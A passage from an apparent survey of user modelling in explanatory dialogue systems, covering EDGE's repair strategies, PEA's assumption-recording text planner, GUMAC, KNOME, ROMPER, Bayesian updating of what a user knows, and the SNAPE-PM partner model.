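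According to Miller, EDGE gathers evidence of what the user knows during the conversation. It can ask directly whether the user knows something, or ask for the value of some quantity and check the answer. A request for clarification also counts as evidence, because someone who asks what a component is probably doesn't know. EDGE then uses logical inference to guess what else the user knows. A user who understands potential dividers, for example, has presumably come across resistors.

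The replies also have an indirect effect, because they can lead EDGE to raise or lower the user's presumed level of expertise, which changes its assumptions about other concepts. If someone claims to be experienced and then asks what a resistor is, EDGE has good reason to revise its assumptions about much more than resistors. This saves many questions, but it can also spread a mistake. Joshua Glasser, who also reviewed the book for *Book reviews*, raises the problem that people's knowledge of a subject is often uneven, which also affected Wallis and Shortliffe's single rating. A hobbyist may know resistors thoroughly but never have used a light-dependent one. EDGE can at least correct the entry for that component when the hobbyist asks about it, which a program that relies only on a declared level can't do.

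### Repair, from conversation analysis to a program

Even so, the model will sometimes be wrong, so EDGE needs a way to recover when the user gets lost. *Repair Work in Human-Computer Dialogue* (Cawsey and Raudaskoski, 1990) takes the idea of repair from conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people organise their talk. In a typical repair, the hearer signals a problem, the speaker fixes it, and the hearer acknowledges the fix. Sometimes the hearer doesn't notice a problem, and the speaker realises from the hearer's reply that a repair is needed. Speakers also often correct themselves before anyone else intervenes.

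A hearer can signal confusion with a puzzled face, a "huh?" or a specific question. They may have misheard a word, not known what it referred to, or failed to follow something complicated. "Huh?" could mean any of these, so the speaker may have to guess the cause from the context and from what the hearer is likely to know.

According to Gilbert, repair requires that the speakers can notice the failure, that the hearer can connect the repair with it, and that there is a way back to the main conversation. He argues that because repair is possible, a speaker can often presume that the hearer knows everything necessary and wait for questions. He calls this "maximum presumption", and a system that used it would not need to build a user model.

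Gilbert makes an exception for teaching, and EDGE is a teaching system. A novice may not know enough to ask the right question, and the listeners in the *Wired* videos rarely showed that they were lost, so maximum presumption would miss many gaps in what the user knows. EDGE starts with a rough guess about the user, asks questions of its own, and relies on repair for whatever these miss.

### The light-detector dialogues

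Cawsey and Raudaskoski print several short exchanges about the light detector. In one, EDGE has just named the circuit's two components, and the user asks what a light-dependent resistor is. EDGE answers that it is a kind of resistor whose resistance depends on the light. It then says "Anyway" and explains that the resistance is quite low when the light is bright.

EDGE had already planned to describe how each component behaves, but it hadn't fixed the order. The user's question brought the light-dependent resistor into focus, so EDGE described that component first. The goals on the agenda are only partly ordered to allow this kind of choice. If the plan had required the fixed resistor to come first, EDGE would have had to leave the user's topic and return to it later. "Anyway" marks the end of the digression for the user.

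When a user interrupts with a question, EDGE normally answers at once. This works well for a brief request for a definition, but may work less well for other interruptions. Core and colleagues found that human tutors sometimes put off a side issue to deal with a more serious error. They warn that a tutor who follows up every side issue may run out of time before teaching the main point.

In another exchange, the user types only "Huh?". EDGE keeps its assumptions about the user in its record of the dialogue, and it searches them for one that could be wrong. It asks whether the user knows what sort of circuit a light detector is. The user says no, so EDGE explains that the detector is a kind of potential divider and returns to the main explanation.

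When the student in Moore's recording said "Oh... uh... uh...", the teacher immediately tried another method. EDGE first asks a question to test its guess about the cause of the confusion. This takes an extra turn but avoids a long explanation of something the user already knows. If the user had said yes, EDGE could have ruled out one possible cause, but it would still have had to find the right one. EDGE can also respond to a failed explanation by choosing a different content rule, such as one that replaces a description with an analogy. In the printed exchange, the repair helps only if the user knows what a potential divider is; otherwise, the user would have to interrupt again.

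EDGE can also start a repair itself. For example, it asks for the output voltage of the light detector, and the user answers "High". EDGE rejects this answer, explains that the circuit is like a heat detector except that its output voltage depends on light instead of heat, and asks the question again. The correction tells the user what the voltage depends on and leaves them to work out the answer, a strategy that Cawsey and Raudaskoski based on research into tutoring.

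The comparison only helps a user who already understands heat detectors. The question also doesn't specify how bright the light is. A user who meant "high in bright light" may have been partly right, but EDGE can't tell that from a one-word answer.

EDGE can respond in this way without recording a false belief, which its overlay couldn't represent. Core and colleagues report that it has remediation plans for specific types of wrong answer. These plans help only if someone has anticipated the type of error and EDGE asks a question that reveals it. Even with these limits, EDGE does more than the novice tutors in Jeong and colleagues' study usually did.

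### When EDGE is the one that doesn't understand

EDGE also needs a way to repair the dialogue when it can't interpret what the user types. In the version that Cawsey and Raudaskoski describe, users typed commands of one or two words. If a user asks what a "light-circuit" is, EDGE recognises the question but not the object, so it repeats the part it recognised and asks "what?" in place of the object. The user can see which word to change and types the full name. If EDGE recognises the circuit but not the type of question, it asks what the user wants to know about it.

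When EDGE recognises neither, it asks "what?". If the input isn't in the form of a command, it tells the user which forms it accepts, and after repeated errors it lists the relevant objects and question types. The examples come from earlier work by Raudaskoski. In these replies, EDGE uses whatever it did understand to narrow down the mistake, whereas a standard error message would leave the user to find it. Cawsey and Raudaskoski expected this to matter even more for systems that accept ordinary language.

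### What happened when people used it

These exchanges were chosen to illustrate how EDGE's mechanisms work. Cawsey also tried the system on users. Carberry reports that people used it to get explanations of four circuits while Cawsey recorded the sessions. At the end of each session, the user filled in a questionnaire about how well EDGE performed and how acceptable it was. The main purpose was to find ways to improve the system rather than to test whether its approach to explanation was right.

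The trial seems to have been productive for that purpose. Cooper writes that Cawsey was hard on her own system, listing many inadequacies that users had noticed. She dealt with some of them, but others would have required substantial changes to how EDGE generated explanations. Cawsey and Raudaskoski also mention an evaluation of an early version with menus, and say that the interactive approach "proved useful".

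Reviewers have judged this evidence differently. Cooper considered Cawsey's emphasis on empirical work in both design and evaluation truly distinctive within AI. Miller called the evaluation anecdotal because it used a small set of people and made no formal comparison. Both descriptions are fair. Cawsey went further than Paris, who reported no test on novices. But the trial had no group that read the same explanations without being able to interrupt, so it can't show whether the questions and repairs helped anyone understand a circuit. A questionnaire about acceptability can't show that either.

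### Where the design falls short

EDGE's most obvious restriction is that its menus and short commands don't let users make remarks like the second driver's "I know about the bridge". Core and colleagues also object that menus in tutoring let students recognise a correct answer when the aim is for them to construct it themselves. This affects the user model too, because picking the right item from a list is weaker evidence of knowledge than explaining it in one's own words.

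Carberry finds EDGE's use of discourse markers and comments such as "I will now explain" rather rigid. Its templates are also simple, so it can change which facts it gives more easily than how it words them. Cooper notes that EDGE could use circuit diagrams as well as text, which partly makes up for this.

Carberry also criticises how little users can direct the explanation. Glasser argues more strongly that such systems do a lot to get their message across but offer no other message. This goes a little too far, because users could at least ask what a component was, though only within an explanation whose topic and goals EDGE had set. Carberry adds that EDGE lacks a general model of the intentions behind a dialogue, whereas Moore and Paris's planner recorded each utterance's intended effect on the hearer.

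Core and colleagues identify two problems for anyone extending EDGE. The system has only a few teaching strategies, and although Cawsey separated the lesson from the conversation, the planner still has to maintain the student model and the record of the dialogue as well as plan.

Glasser's main objection is the amount of work needed to prepare EDGE's knowledge. Before EDGE can explain a circuit, somebody has to break down everything about it into connected facts, largely by hand, and supply suitable words and phrases for the output. This is a lot of work even for a small subject, and Glasser thought it worthwhile only for a system that many people would use. A course on basic electronics may well justify the effort, since the facts about a light detector are the same for every student.

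### Explaining a device and explaining a decision

All of EDGE's explanations are about circuits. Its content rules cover a device's function, structure and behaviour, but not why EDGE itself chose an analogy or skipped a definition. Miller therefore places the work in intelligent tutoring rather than among systems that explain themselves, though he thinks many of its lessons carry over. Glasser was less hopeful, because the information needed to explain an expert system's behaviour changes with every run and so can't be prepared in advance, as Cawsey prepared the facts about her circuits.

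MYCIN had almost the opposite strengths, with a trace of its own reasoning but nothing like EDGE's response to "Huh?". A system that explains itself needs both, and Cawsey's design suggests how to combine them, because the dialogue rules don't depend on the subject. In principle, a record of the system's reasoning could replace the circuit facts. When a user got lost, the system could still look for a mistaken assumption, test it with a question, and return to the main explanation. In *Generating Interactive Explanations*, Cawsey (1991) had advisory and help systems in mind as well as tutors, since they too may have to explain something too complex to present all at once.

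The remediation plans would have to change too. EDGE can usually treat a disagreement about a circuit as the user's error, because its designers had good reason to trust the facts they supplied. But a route planner would also have to accept corrections from the second driver.

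## How can a system recover when it has misjudged the user?

Moore and Paris argue that nobody can guarantee a user model is complete or correct, however carefully it is built. Writing a detailed model of every user by hand takes too long and leads to mistakes, and it was doubtful that a program could build one itself. They therefore designed a system that bases its explanations on the best assumptions available and records them. If the user reacts badly, whether with a precise question, the same question again, or just "Huh?", the system uses the record to find the assumption that was wrong.

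Moore and Paris's system uses an overlay model, which can be wrong in two ways. It is incomplete if it omits something the user knows, and incorrect if it includes something the user doesn't know. Moore and Paris set misconceptions aside, so their system neither detects nor corrects them.

### Keeping the reasons behind the advice

The example system, the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), suggests improvements to LISP programs. The user says which qualities matter, such as readability or ease of maintenance. PEA might then recommend replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Both can give a variable a value. For example, (SETQ X 1) gives the variable X the value 1. SETF can also store a value in other places, such as one half of a pair. PEA treats the more general command as easier to maintain.

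In an ordinary expert system, a programmer would write a rule that replaces SETQ with SETF without recording the reason. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline had the same problem. PEA's developers avoided it by using a framework for building expert systems, which Paris describes in detail in *Explainable Expert Systems*. The builder supplies general plans and facts about the subject separately, and a component called the program writer derives the specific actions from them.

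For PEA, the program writer starts with the goal of making a program easier to maintain. A general plan turns this into the goal of applying changes that improve maintainability. No plan achieves that goal directly, so the program writer uses its facts about LISP to restate it. It first splits the changes into local ones, which affect a single expression, and distributed ones, which involve several parts of the program. It then replaces "local changes that improve maintainability" with their definition, which is changes whose new form has a more general use than the old form. Finally, it lists the individual changes that fit the definition, including replacing SETQ with SETF.

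The program writer saves each step in a design history, so PEA can later explain why it recommends SETF. Paris admits that some programmers may disagree that SETF is easier to maintain, but says this makes it more important for them to see the reason.

### Planning an explanation that can be repaired

The design history doesn't record what PEA has told the user, or why it put things that way. Many earlier text generators used schemas, which are standard patterns for a text, such as giving an object's class, then its properties, then an example. Moore and Paris show in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* that schemas leave out the purpose of each part. A schema could have PEA recommend SETF, contrast it with SETQ and define an unfamiliar term, but it would not record that the contrast is meant to persuade the user or that the definition is meant to teach the term. If the user didn't follow,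 the system could explain the whole thing another way, but it couldn't tell which part to fix.

Moore and Paris's text planner builds explanations from operators that state their purpose. Each operator has up to four parts:

| Part | What it contains | In the operator for recommending an action |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The goal it can achieve | The user wants to do the action |
| Constraints | Conditions for using it | The recommendation is the main point of this part of the text |
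| Nucleus | The main thing to express | Recommend the action |
| Satellites | Supporting goals, required or optional | Persuade the user; make sure the user can do it |

The nucleus and satellites may themselves be goals, which the planner breaks down with further operators until it reaches simple acts, such as informing or recommending. A separate program turns these acts into English sentences. The planner then saves the whole tree of goals as a text plan, along with its assumptions about the user and the operators it could have used instead.

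The planner treats constraints on the subject matter differently from constraints on the user. For example, one operator persuades the user to perform an action by showing how it serves one of the user's goals. The operator requires that the action be a step towards some goal and that the user have that goal. The planner treats PEA's knowledge of LISP as reliable, so it rejects the operator if the first constraint fails. But if the goal is missing from the user model, the planner can assume that the user has it and note the assumption in the text plan.

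The planner may also assume that the user knows a word. It works with compact concepts and determines which terms a sentence needs only when generating it. If the user model doesn't list a term, the planner can use the term anyway and record an assumption, or it can add a definition. Moore and Paris call these the terse and verbose modes. They quote a doctor who adds a definition in conversation, recommending that a migraine patient take something "prophylactically" and then explaining that this means preventing headaches before they start.

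### Scoring the alternatives

Often several operators could achieve the same goal. The planner scores each one on five features: how many assumptions it needs, how many of its concepts the user knows, how many of its concepts have already come up in the dialogue, how specific its constraints are, and how much text it would produce. To put these scores on a common scale, the planner divides each by a maximum, usually the highest among the candidates. It then multiplies each score by a weight, which is positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones, and adds the results.

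Suppose PEA has to explain "generalized variable", LISP's term for any storage location that a program can reach through an access function, a function that finds a stored value. Moore and Paris give −0.9 as an example of a weight for strongly avoiding assumptions. If the weight for known concepts is 0.5 and the other scores are equal, the calculation is:

| Way of explaining the term | Known concepts used | Known-concept score | Assumption score | Total |
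|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what class of thing it belongs to and how it differs | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.25 |
| Generalize from simple variables | 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.50 |
| Give examples | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.25 |

The planner therefore generalizes from simple variables, but a single missing entry in the user model would change the explanation. If the model did not list simple variables, this method would need one assumption and would use only three known concepts. Its total would fall to 0.5 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, while the totals for the other two methods would rise to 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.33.

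Dividing by the maximum means that if only one candidate needs any assumptions, it gets the full penalty whether it needs one or five. Moore and Paris set the weights by hand and kept them fixed throughout a dialogue. They suggested that a later system might adjust the weights for different types of user or in response to the user's reactions.

### From SETQ to an example

Before the dialogue starts, PEA assumes every user knows some basic ideas, including storage locations and access functions. It also reads the user's program. If the program contains (SETQ X 1), PEA infers that the user understands SETQ, assignment, values and simple variables. Moore and Paris admit this inference is too simple, since someone may use a command incorrectly, but they rely on later questions to make mistaken inferences less serious.

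In their example, the user wants the program to be more readable and easier to maintain. PEA is in terse mode, so it recommends replacing SETQ with SETF without giving a reason. The user asks "Why?", and the planner takes on the goal of persuading the user. The design history lists six goals that the replacement serves, ranging from making that particular change to improving the program. The user model contains two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain. The planner chooses the second because it is more specific, which lets the explanation leave out reasoning the user already knows.

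PEA replies that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain and defines the kind of change that does this. It adds that SETF can assign a value to any generalized variable, while SETQ works only for simple variables. The answer still begins with a goal the user chose a moment earlier. More importantly, the user model doesn't list "generalized variable", so the planner has assumed that the user knows the term.

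When the user types "Huh?", PEA searches the text plan behind its last answer, finds the assumption that the user knows the term "generalized variable", and tries to explain the term. Based on its scores, it chooses to generalize from simple variables, so it says that these are storage locations named by symbols, and that generalized variables are storage locations that any access function can name. EDGE also looked for a doubtful assumption after a "Huh?", but it asked the user about it before explaining anything.

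The user types "Huh?" again. The last explanation used only concepts listed in the user model, so no recorded assumption could account for the confusion. PEA concludes that it has failed to explain the term and checks which methods it hasn't tried. A recovery rule selects examples next, if possible. PEA gives as examples the two halves of a pair, which the functions CAR and CDR retrieve. It treats them as familiar to the user because both functions appear in the user's program.

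Moore and Paris defend this order with a recorded conversation between a student and a teaching assistant about the C programming language. The assistant first explains in general terms that C gives a procedure a copy of a variable's value. When the student asks what this means, the assistant gives an example in which a variable contains 3. A procedure copies the 3 and adds 1 to its copy, but the original variable still contains 3. A general description covers many cases if the listener understands it, while a listener who starts with examples has to work out the rule. Moore and Paris cite earlier research suggesting that examples help when a general description has failed.

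PEA may still have misjudged the cause of the second "Huh?". Perhaps the user doesn't know what an access function is, although PEA assumes that everyone does. The examples use the term again, so they would help this user only if CAR and CDR made its meaning clear.

An incorrect user model is harder to recover from than an incomplete one. If a term is missing from the model, the planner records an assumption that the user knows it, and can find that assumption immediately when the user says "Huh?". The planner records no such assumption if the model wrongly lists the term as known. Moore and Paris consider what would happen if the model had wrongly listed "generalized variable" as known. PEA would try to plan the whole explanation again and, if it had no other method, would offer a menu of questions, including one about the term. The user could still get the right answer, but would have to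 identify the problem themselves.

### What does a bare "Why?" refer to?

The PEA system can take "Huh?" as a sign that something has gone wrong, but a second "Why?" may come from a user who understood the explanation and wants to know more. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) propose interpreting such questions with the same record of goals, plans and assumptions that the system uses to repair its explanations.

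Paris gives an example from another version of the SETQ dialogue. PEA says that it is making the program easier to maintain by applying changes that do this, and that replacing SETQ with SETF is one of them. The user asks "Why?". This could mean:

- Why does replacing SETQ with SETF make the program easier to maintain?
- Why is PEA using changes of this kind to make the program easier to maintain?
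- Why is PEA trying to make the program easier to maintain at all?

MYCIN would have chosen the last meaning, because it always answered another WHY by moving up to the next goal. According to Paris, most people would take the question to be about whatever the system had just said. PEA's text plan shows that its latest point was about SETQ and SETF, so PEA chooses the first meaning and explains that SETF has a more general use. This is sensible here, since the user had asked for a program that was easier to maintain and is unlikely to question that goal.

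The user will sometimes be asking about something other than the most recent point, especially after a long answer. Moore and Swartout (1990), in *Pointing*, suggest letting users point to the part of the explanation they want to ask about, which would avoid much of the difficulty of working out what a typed question refers to. In PEA, the user highlights some text and chooses from a menu of questions about it. The system still needs the text plan to determine what the highlighted words were meant to do. The menu also limits what users can express, as EDGE's menus did.

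### How much does the system need to know in advance?

Moore and Paris draw on Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, in arguing that a system should rely on feedback. In *Realism about user modelling* (1989), she argued that a system would often have too little evidence to build a detailed model of its user, even if its language skills were far better than those of any system at the time. John Self, who worked on tutoring systems, was also sceptical of detailed models.

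Sparck Jones gives the example of an imaginary system that calculates social security benefits. A clerk types in answers on behalf of an elderly, disabled woman, who reports a pension of 17 pounds and 3 pence. Her mention of the pence might suggest that she is honest, or only that she likes to be accurate. She says nothing about her housing, perhaps because she doesn't know that it matters or because she is hiding something. The clerk's attitude may also affect how the answers reach the system.

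Wrong guesses about the user can make a system's replies worse. In another of Sparck Jones's examples, a customer asks a computerised travel agent about going to Istanbul by train. The customer may want to save money, enjoy the journey or avoid flying. If the agent guesses enjoyment and suggests the Orient Express, it may puzzle the customer. If it asks about the reason, it may irritate a customer who has no particular reason. Sparck Jones thinks it is often safer just to list the trains and let customers apply their own knowledge of what they want.

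She doesn't reject user models altogether. She thinks a system should do all it can to learn the facts about a person that its decision depends on, such as the woman's disability, but should be much more cautious about facts that would only make the conversation quicker or more agreeable. In PEA, the user's grasp of "generalized variable" seems to be the second kind of fact, because the recommendation to use SETF doesn't depend on it. In a tutoring system, what the student knows is central to deciding what to teach, and the subject is usually narrow enough to make modelling easier.

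Feedback lets PEA work with a weaker user model, but its planner still can't choose a persuasive reason without some information or assumption about the user's goals. Moore and Paris say that the system can work adequately with no information about the user, but they expect better explanations when it has some.

Cawsey sees user modelling and interaction as supporting each other, because each reply from the user improves the model that shapes the system's next turn. PEA explains first and waits for the user to complain, whereas EDGE can ask the user a question before the explanation goes wrong.

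Much of this difference comes from the systems' purposes. Moore and Paris point out that a tutor has a set of topics to cover, so EDGE can plan a long explanation and tell a user who asks about a later topic that it is coming soon. An adviser such as PEA usually explains only when asked, and Moore and Paris think it should not test users who have shown no sign of difficulty. They regard the two approaches as complementary and suggest combining them.

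Neither side had good evidence that its approach helped users understand more. Paris lists several research groups that adopted the text planner, but this shows only that developers found it useful. Cawsey (1995), reviewing Moore's book *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, praises the general approach but criticises the lack of any evaluation. She also objects to the assumption that adapting an explanation to the user necessarily makes it better. She admits that most researchers in the field, herself included, shared this weakness, and calls for studies comparing adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

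### Users who say nothing

Relying on feedback works only if users say when they are confused, and the listeners in the *Wired* videos seldom did. A user may be embarrassed, in a hurry, or hoping that the next sentence will clear things up. If PEA uses "generalized variable" assuming the user knows the term, and the user says nothing, the assumption stays in the text plan and PEA never acts on it.

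A user's silence can also introduce errors into the user model. Moore and Paris suggest that if the system explains a concept and the user asks nothing more about it, the system can record that the user now knows it. TAILOR updated its model in much the same way. If a confused user stayed silent, the model would wrongly record that they knew the term "generalized variable". The next time PEA used the term, it would not record the user's understanding as an assumption, so a later "Huh?" would not lead it to check that term first. Moore and Paris accept that researchers still need to study what a system should conclude from users' follow-up behaviour. Until then, a safer rule would be to record only that the system has explained the concept, and to keep treating the user's understanding of it as an assumption.

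Users who wrongly believe they have understood are harder to help, because they have no reason to complain. Suppose the planner tells the first driver that the bridge is closed, and the driver thinks of a different bridge. The driver may accept the answer and later turn onto the closed route. Better records of the planner's assumptions would not help unless the driver did something to reveal the mistake.

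The system could ask the driver which bridge they have in mind, or ask them to explain the route back to it. Moore and Paris mention that a system can ask about unfamiliar concepts, as EDGE did, instead of making assumptions. Such questions could expose a confusion the user is unaware of, but checking every term would make even a short answer tedious, and Sparck Jones's traveller might find the questions irritating. The system would have to choose which assumptions to check, based on how likely each is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. To judge how likely an assumption is to be wrong, it needs some estimate of what the user already knows.

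## How can a system infer what the user already knows?

A system can ask users what they know, or it can infer this from what they say and do for other reasons. Kass and Finin call the first explicit acquisition and the second implicit acquisition, and their 1989 paper, *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, recommends using both. Implicit evidence requires no extra effort from the user, but each kind can mislead.

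| What the system observes | What it may infer | Why this may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user uses a term | The user knows the concept | People repeat words they have only heard |
| The user asks what a term means | The user doesn't know it | The user may be checking what the system means by it |
| The user leaves out something relevant | The user doesn't know that it matters | The user may think the system already has it |
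| The system has explained the concept | The user now knows it | The user may not have followed, or may have forgotten |
| The user seems to be a beginner | The user lacks advanced concepts | People's knowledge is uneven |
| The user's question assumes something false | The user has a misconception | The user may have made a slip, or the system may be wrong |

### Listening in on two investors

GUMAC, a program that Kass and Finin describe in their 1988 article, built its user model by eavesdropping on the conversation between a user and an advisory system. They developed its rules from transcripts of a Philadelphia radio programme on which an expert gave financial advice. Three of the rules turn Grice's maxims into inferences, on the assumption that someone who comes for advice is cooperating:

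- **Direct statement:** if the user tells the system something, the user believes it and has some knowledge of the concepts in it.
- **Relevancy:** if the user offers a piece of information while the system is pursuing a goal, the user believes that the information helps to achieve the goal.
- **Sufficiency:** if the system needs something from the user and the user doesn't supply it, then the user doesn't know the goal, doesn't see that the information is relevant, thinks the system can manage without it, or can't provide it.

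Kass and Finin apply the rules to two investors with identical finances, each with $10,000 to invest. The system asks for the yearly income. The first investor says that he earns $35,000, his wife earns $15,000, and they get $5,000 from investments. By the relevancy rule, the system concludes that he knows a spouse's pay and investment returns count towards the total. The second investor says only that he earns $35,000, so the system has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works, and how much she makes. By the sufficiency rule, it takes such omissions as signs that he doesn't know how it works out his income.

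Another rule generalizes from examples. The first investor has mentioned a savings account, a checking account and a certificate of deposit, so GUMAC infers that he also knows the broader concept of a bank security.

The system advises both investors to buy growth stocks. If the first asks why, it can skip the calculation of his income and start with the choice between types of investment. He has never used the term "debt security", so the system introduces it with bank securities and Treasury bills as examples. The second investor needs to know how his income and obligations affect the choice. The system should preferably explain this in short pieces and check that he understands each one.

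The conclusion about the second investor is weakly supported, because the system asked for "your yearly income" and $35,000 is a correct answer. He may know that his wife's pay matters. GUMAC allows for such mistakes by treating its conclusions as defaults, which hold until something contradicts them. Kass and Finin translated the users' sentences into a formal language by hand and wrote the explanations themselves, because GUMAC had no explanation generator. The example therefore doesn't show how often the rules are right about real users.

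### Crossing users with facts

GUMAC infers little about what the user knows of subjects that never come up. KNOME, which David Chin built in the 1980s for a program that answered questions about the UNIX operating system, filled such gaps with two sets of stereotypes. It sorted users by expertise and facts about UNIX by difficulty, then related each class of user to each class of fact. The program worked out the user's level during the conversation and left out of its answers whatever the user presumably knew.

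Suppose KNOME assumes that every intermediate user knows all the easy facts. If a user asks even one question about an easy command, the system rules out the intermediate level and anything above it, and so lowers its estimate of how well the user knows many harder commands. The method also saves the system's builders work. Stating separately what four types of user know about 500 facts would take 2,000 judgements, whereas rating each fact for difficulty takes 500 judgements and a small table. But KNOME shares the weakness of EDGE's single expertise level, because a beginner may know one advanced command very well.

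*A review and synthesis of user modelling in intelligent systems* (Kok, 1991) describes a related help system, SC-UM, which stored a number for each concept, from 0 if the user didn't know it to 1 if the user did. SC-UM had four stereotypes, based on a questionnaire that 19 people filled in, but used them only where the conversation gave no evidence about the individual user. It also reasoned from prerequisites. Someone who knows a special form of the mail command presumably knows the ordinary form, and someone who doesn't know a basic command presumably doesn't know the commands that build on it.

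A user's question can show what they know as well as what they don't. Kok takes an example from XTRA, which let people question an expert system on income tax. A user who asks whether a personal computer is deductible as a business expense evidently knows what a business expense is.

When two inferences about the same concept disagreed, SC-UM crudely kept the higher value. If the user seemed to know a term at first and then asked what it meant, the system would apparently keep its earlier estimate that the user knew it.

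### When is it worth asking outright?

A system can try to settle such conflicts by asking the user. Derek Sleeman's system UMFE questioned users about their knowledge before it explained anything. Kass and Finin object that this takes a long time and that people are often mistaken about what they know. But they also think that GUMAC, which asked nothing and began with an empty model of every new user, was too extreme for practical use. They suggest starting from a model of the average user and using the implicit rules to correct it.

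How much a system should ask depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Kass and Finin (1989) give the example of a program that translates diplomatic messages, where misjudging what the sender means could do serious harm. Such a system needs high confidence in its assumptions. If an error does little damage, the system can guess and correct the mistake later, as PEA did with "generalized variable".

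It isn't always worth asking what the user knows, even when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Suppose the route planner estimates a 30% chance that a driver doesn't know the bridge is closed, and not knowing would delay that driver by 20 minutes. Saying nothing would then cause an average delay of six minutes, which is far too long. But the planner has no reason to ask "Do you know the bridge is closed?" when it can say "The bridge is closed" in less time. A question is worth asking when the possible answers call for quite different explanations and giving both would take longer than asking. One example is EDGE's choice between describing a circuit in full and comparing it with a familiar one.

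A system can learn what the user knows from questions it needs to ask anyway. In a dialogue invented by Kok, a tax adviser asks for the user's "assessable income", and the user doesn't understand. The adviser asks instead for income before taxes minus deductions. In its next question, it avoids the word "solvency" and asks how much cash the user has compared with debts.

### Beliefs the system doesn't share

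Questions and implicit rules help only if the user model can represent what they reveal. An overlay records only which of the system's own facts the user knows, so it can show that the second driver doesn't know the motorway is slower today, but not that the driver thinks it is faster. The planner would treat this driver like one who had no opinion about the motorway, and might never mention the motorway at all.

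Kass and Finin describe two ways to extend a user model. A differential model compares what the user does with what an expert would have done. If the expert would have used a fact and the user didn't, the model marks it as unknown to the user. If the expert wouldn't have used it either, the model leaves it unmarked. This separates ignorance from lack of evidence, but the model still doesn't represent the user's false beliefs. A perturbation model represents them by adding altered versions of the system's knowledge, such as typical mistakes in subtraction.

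PROUST, a tutor for beginners in the programming language Pascal, used a library of correct and faulty programming plans in this way. Kok reports that in a trial on about 300 student programs, PROUST fully analysed more than 70% of them and correctly identified 95% of the bugs in those. But the programs were solutions to just two exercises, so PROUST's designers could anticipate most of the mistakes. People may hold any number of false beliefs about a less tightly defined subject.

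GUMAC could record one kind of false belief without a library of misconceptions, in which the user wrongly linked two concepts that were already in the system's own knowledge. For example, if the system asked for a user's income and the user mentioned property tax, the relevancy rule recorded that the user thought property tax was needed to work out income.

Questions reveal false beliefs through their presuppositions, the things a user takes for granted in asking. Kok repeats an example by Jerrold Kaplan in which someone asks a university database which students failed the course CS200 in spring 1979. The database answers that none did. The user asks whether anyone failed, then how many passed, and gets the answers "No" and "Zero". The user learns that the university didn't give the course only after asking about that directly. Each answer was correct, but the user's first question presupposed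 that the course had taken place. A system that checked this presupposition against its records could have corrected the user at once. MYCIN failed to use a similar clue in the physician's question about *E. coli*.

Kathleen McCoy's program ROMPER generated replies to users who put an object in the wrong class or thought it had a property it doesn't have. For example, someone who asks about the interest on a stock is treating it as if it had a property of bonds. A helpful system would reply that stocks pay no interest and ask whether the user meant a bond.

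To guess what the user has confused, ROMPER looks for a similar object that does have the property the user mentioned. Which objects count as similar depends on the conversation. When a user asks about the penalty for withdrawing early from a Treasury bill, ROMPER replies that there isn't one. If the conversation has been about ways to save, it gives most weight to how long each investment runs and the sums involved, so it asks whether the user was thinking of a money market certificate. If they have been discussing who issues each investment, it suggests a Treasury bond, which has the same issuer.

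McCoy (1988), in *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions*, found that when experts justified a correction, they often seemed to refute whatever might have led to the mistake. Instead of only denying the second driver's belief, the planner could address the reason for it by saying that the motorway is usually faster but has roadworks today.

ROMPER received the user's beliefs as input, so it didn't have to infer them. It also treated any difference between the user's picture of the subject and its own as a misconception on the user's part. Presuppositions reveal only the false beliefs that a user happens to build into a question, and a driver who has the wrong bridge in mind may say "OK" and drive off without revealing the mistake.

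### Weighing one reply against another

Bayes' rule is a better way to decide how much to read into that "OK" than keeping the higher of two numbers. It revises a belief based on how likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false.

In an invented example, a system uses a technical term with no evidence of whether the user knows it, so it sets the probability at 0.5. The user says "OK". People who know the term say this 90% of the time, and people who don't know it still say it 40% of the time, perhaps to be polite. Among 100 such users, 45 of the 50 who know the term say "OK", and so do 20 of the 50 who don't. So 45 of the 65 people who say "OK" know the term, and the system should raise its estimate to 45/65, or about 0.69.

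The user then asks what the term means. Suppose that someone who knows it would do so with probability 0.05, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.5. The new estimate is

(0.69 × 0.05) ÷ (0.69 × 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.5) = 0.18.

The question changes the estimate more than the "OK" does because it separates the two groups better. People who don't know the term are ten times as likely to ask about it as people who do, whereas people who know it are only a little over twice as likely to say "OK" as people who don't. The calculation assumes that the two replies are independent given whether the user knows the term, and that nobody has explained the term in between. Once the system answers the question, its estimate of the probability that the user knows the term should rise again.

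Silence can be treated the same way. If 98% of the people who understand a remark let it pass, and 90% of those who don't understand it do the same, silence raises the estimated probability that the user understood from 0.5 to only 0.52. Figures like these seem plausible, because the *Wired* listeners hardly ever said that they were lost, but they will differ from person to person. Silence from someone who usually interrupts is much better evidence of understanding than silence from someone who never does.

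### SNAPE-PM: modelling the listener as well as the knowledge

Researchers at Bielefeld University built a system that accounts for this difference between people when it explains the board game Quarto, in which your opponent chooses the piece you have to place. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes the system's partner model, the researchers' term for a user model that changes throughout the conversation.

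The partner model has two parts. The first is a network of facts about the game, with an estimate of how well the user understands each one. Positive feedback on a fact raises its estimate and negative feedback lowers it. The network also stores how complex each fact is and which other facts it depends on.

The second part describes the user by four traits, and the system estimates whether each is low, medium or high:

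| Trait | Evidence | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise with board games | Share of remarks that get positive feedback | Experts get more comparisons with other games |
| Cognitive load, the demand on working memory | Typing speed and deletions, compared with the user's own average | A heavier load means fewer facts at a time |
| Attentiveness | How often the user gives any feedback | Inattentive users get repetition in preference to examples |
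| Cooperativeness | How often the user types a question | Silence from a cooperative user counts more as understanding |

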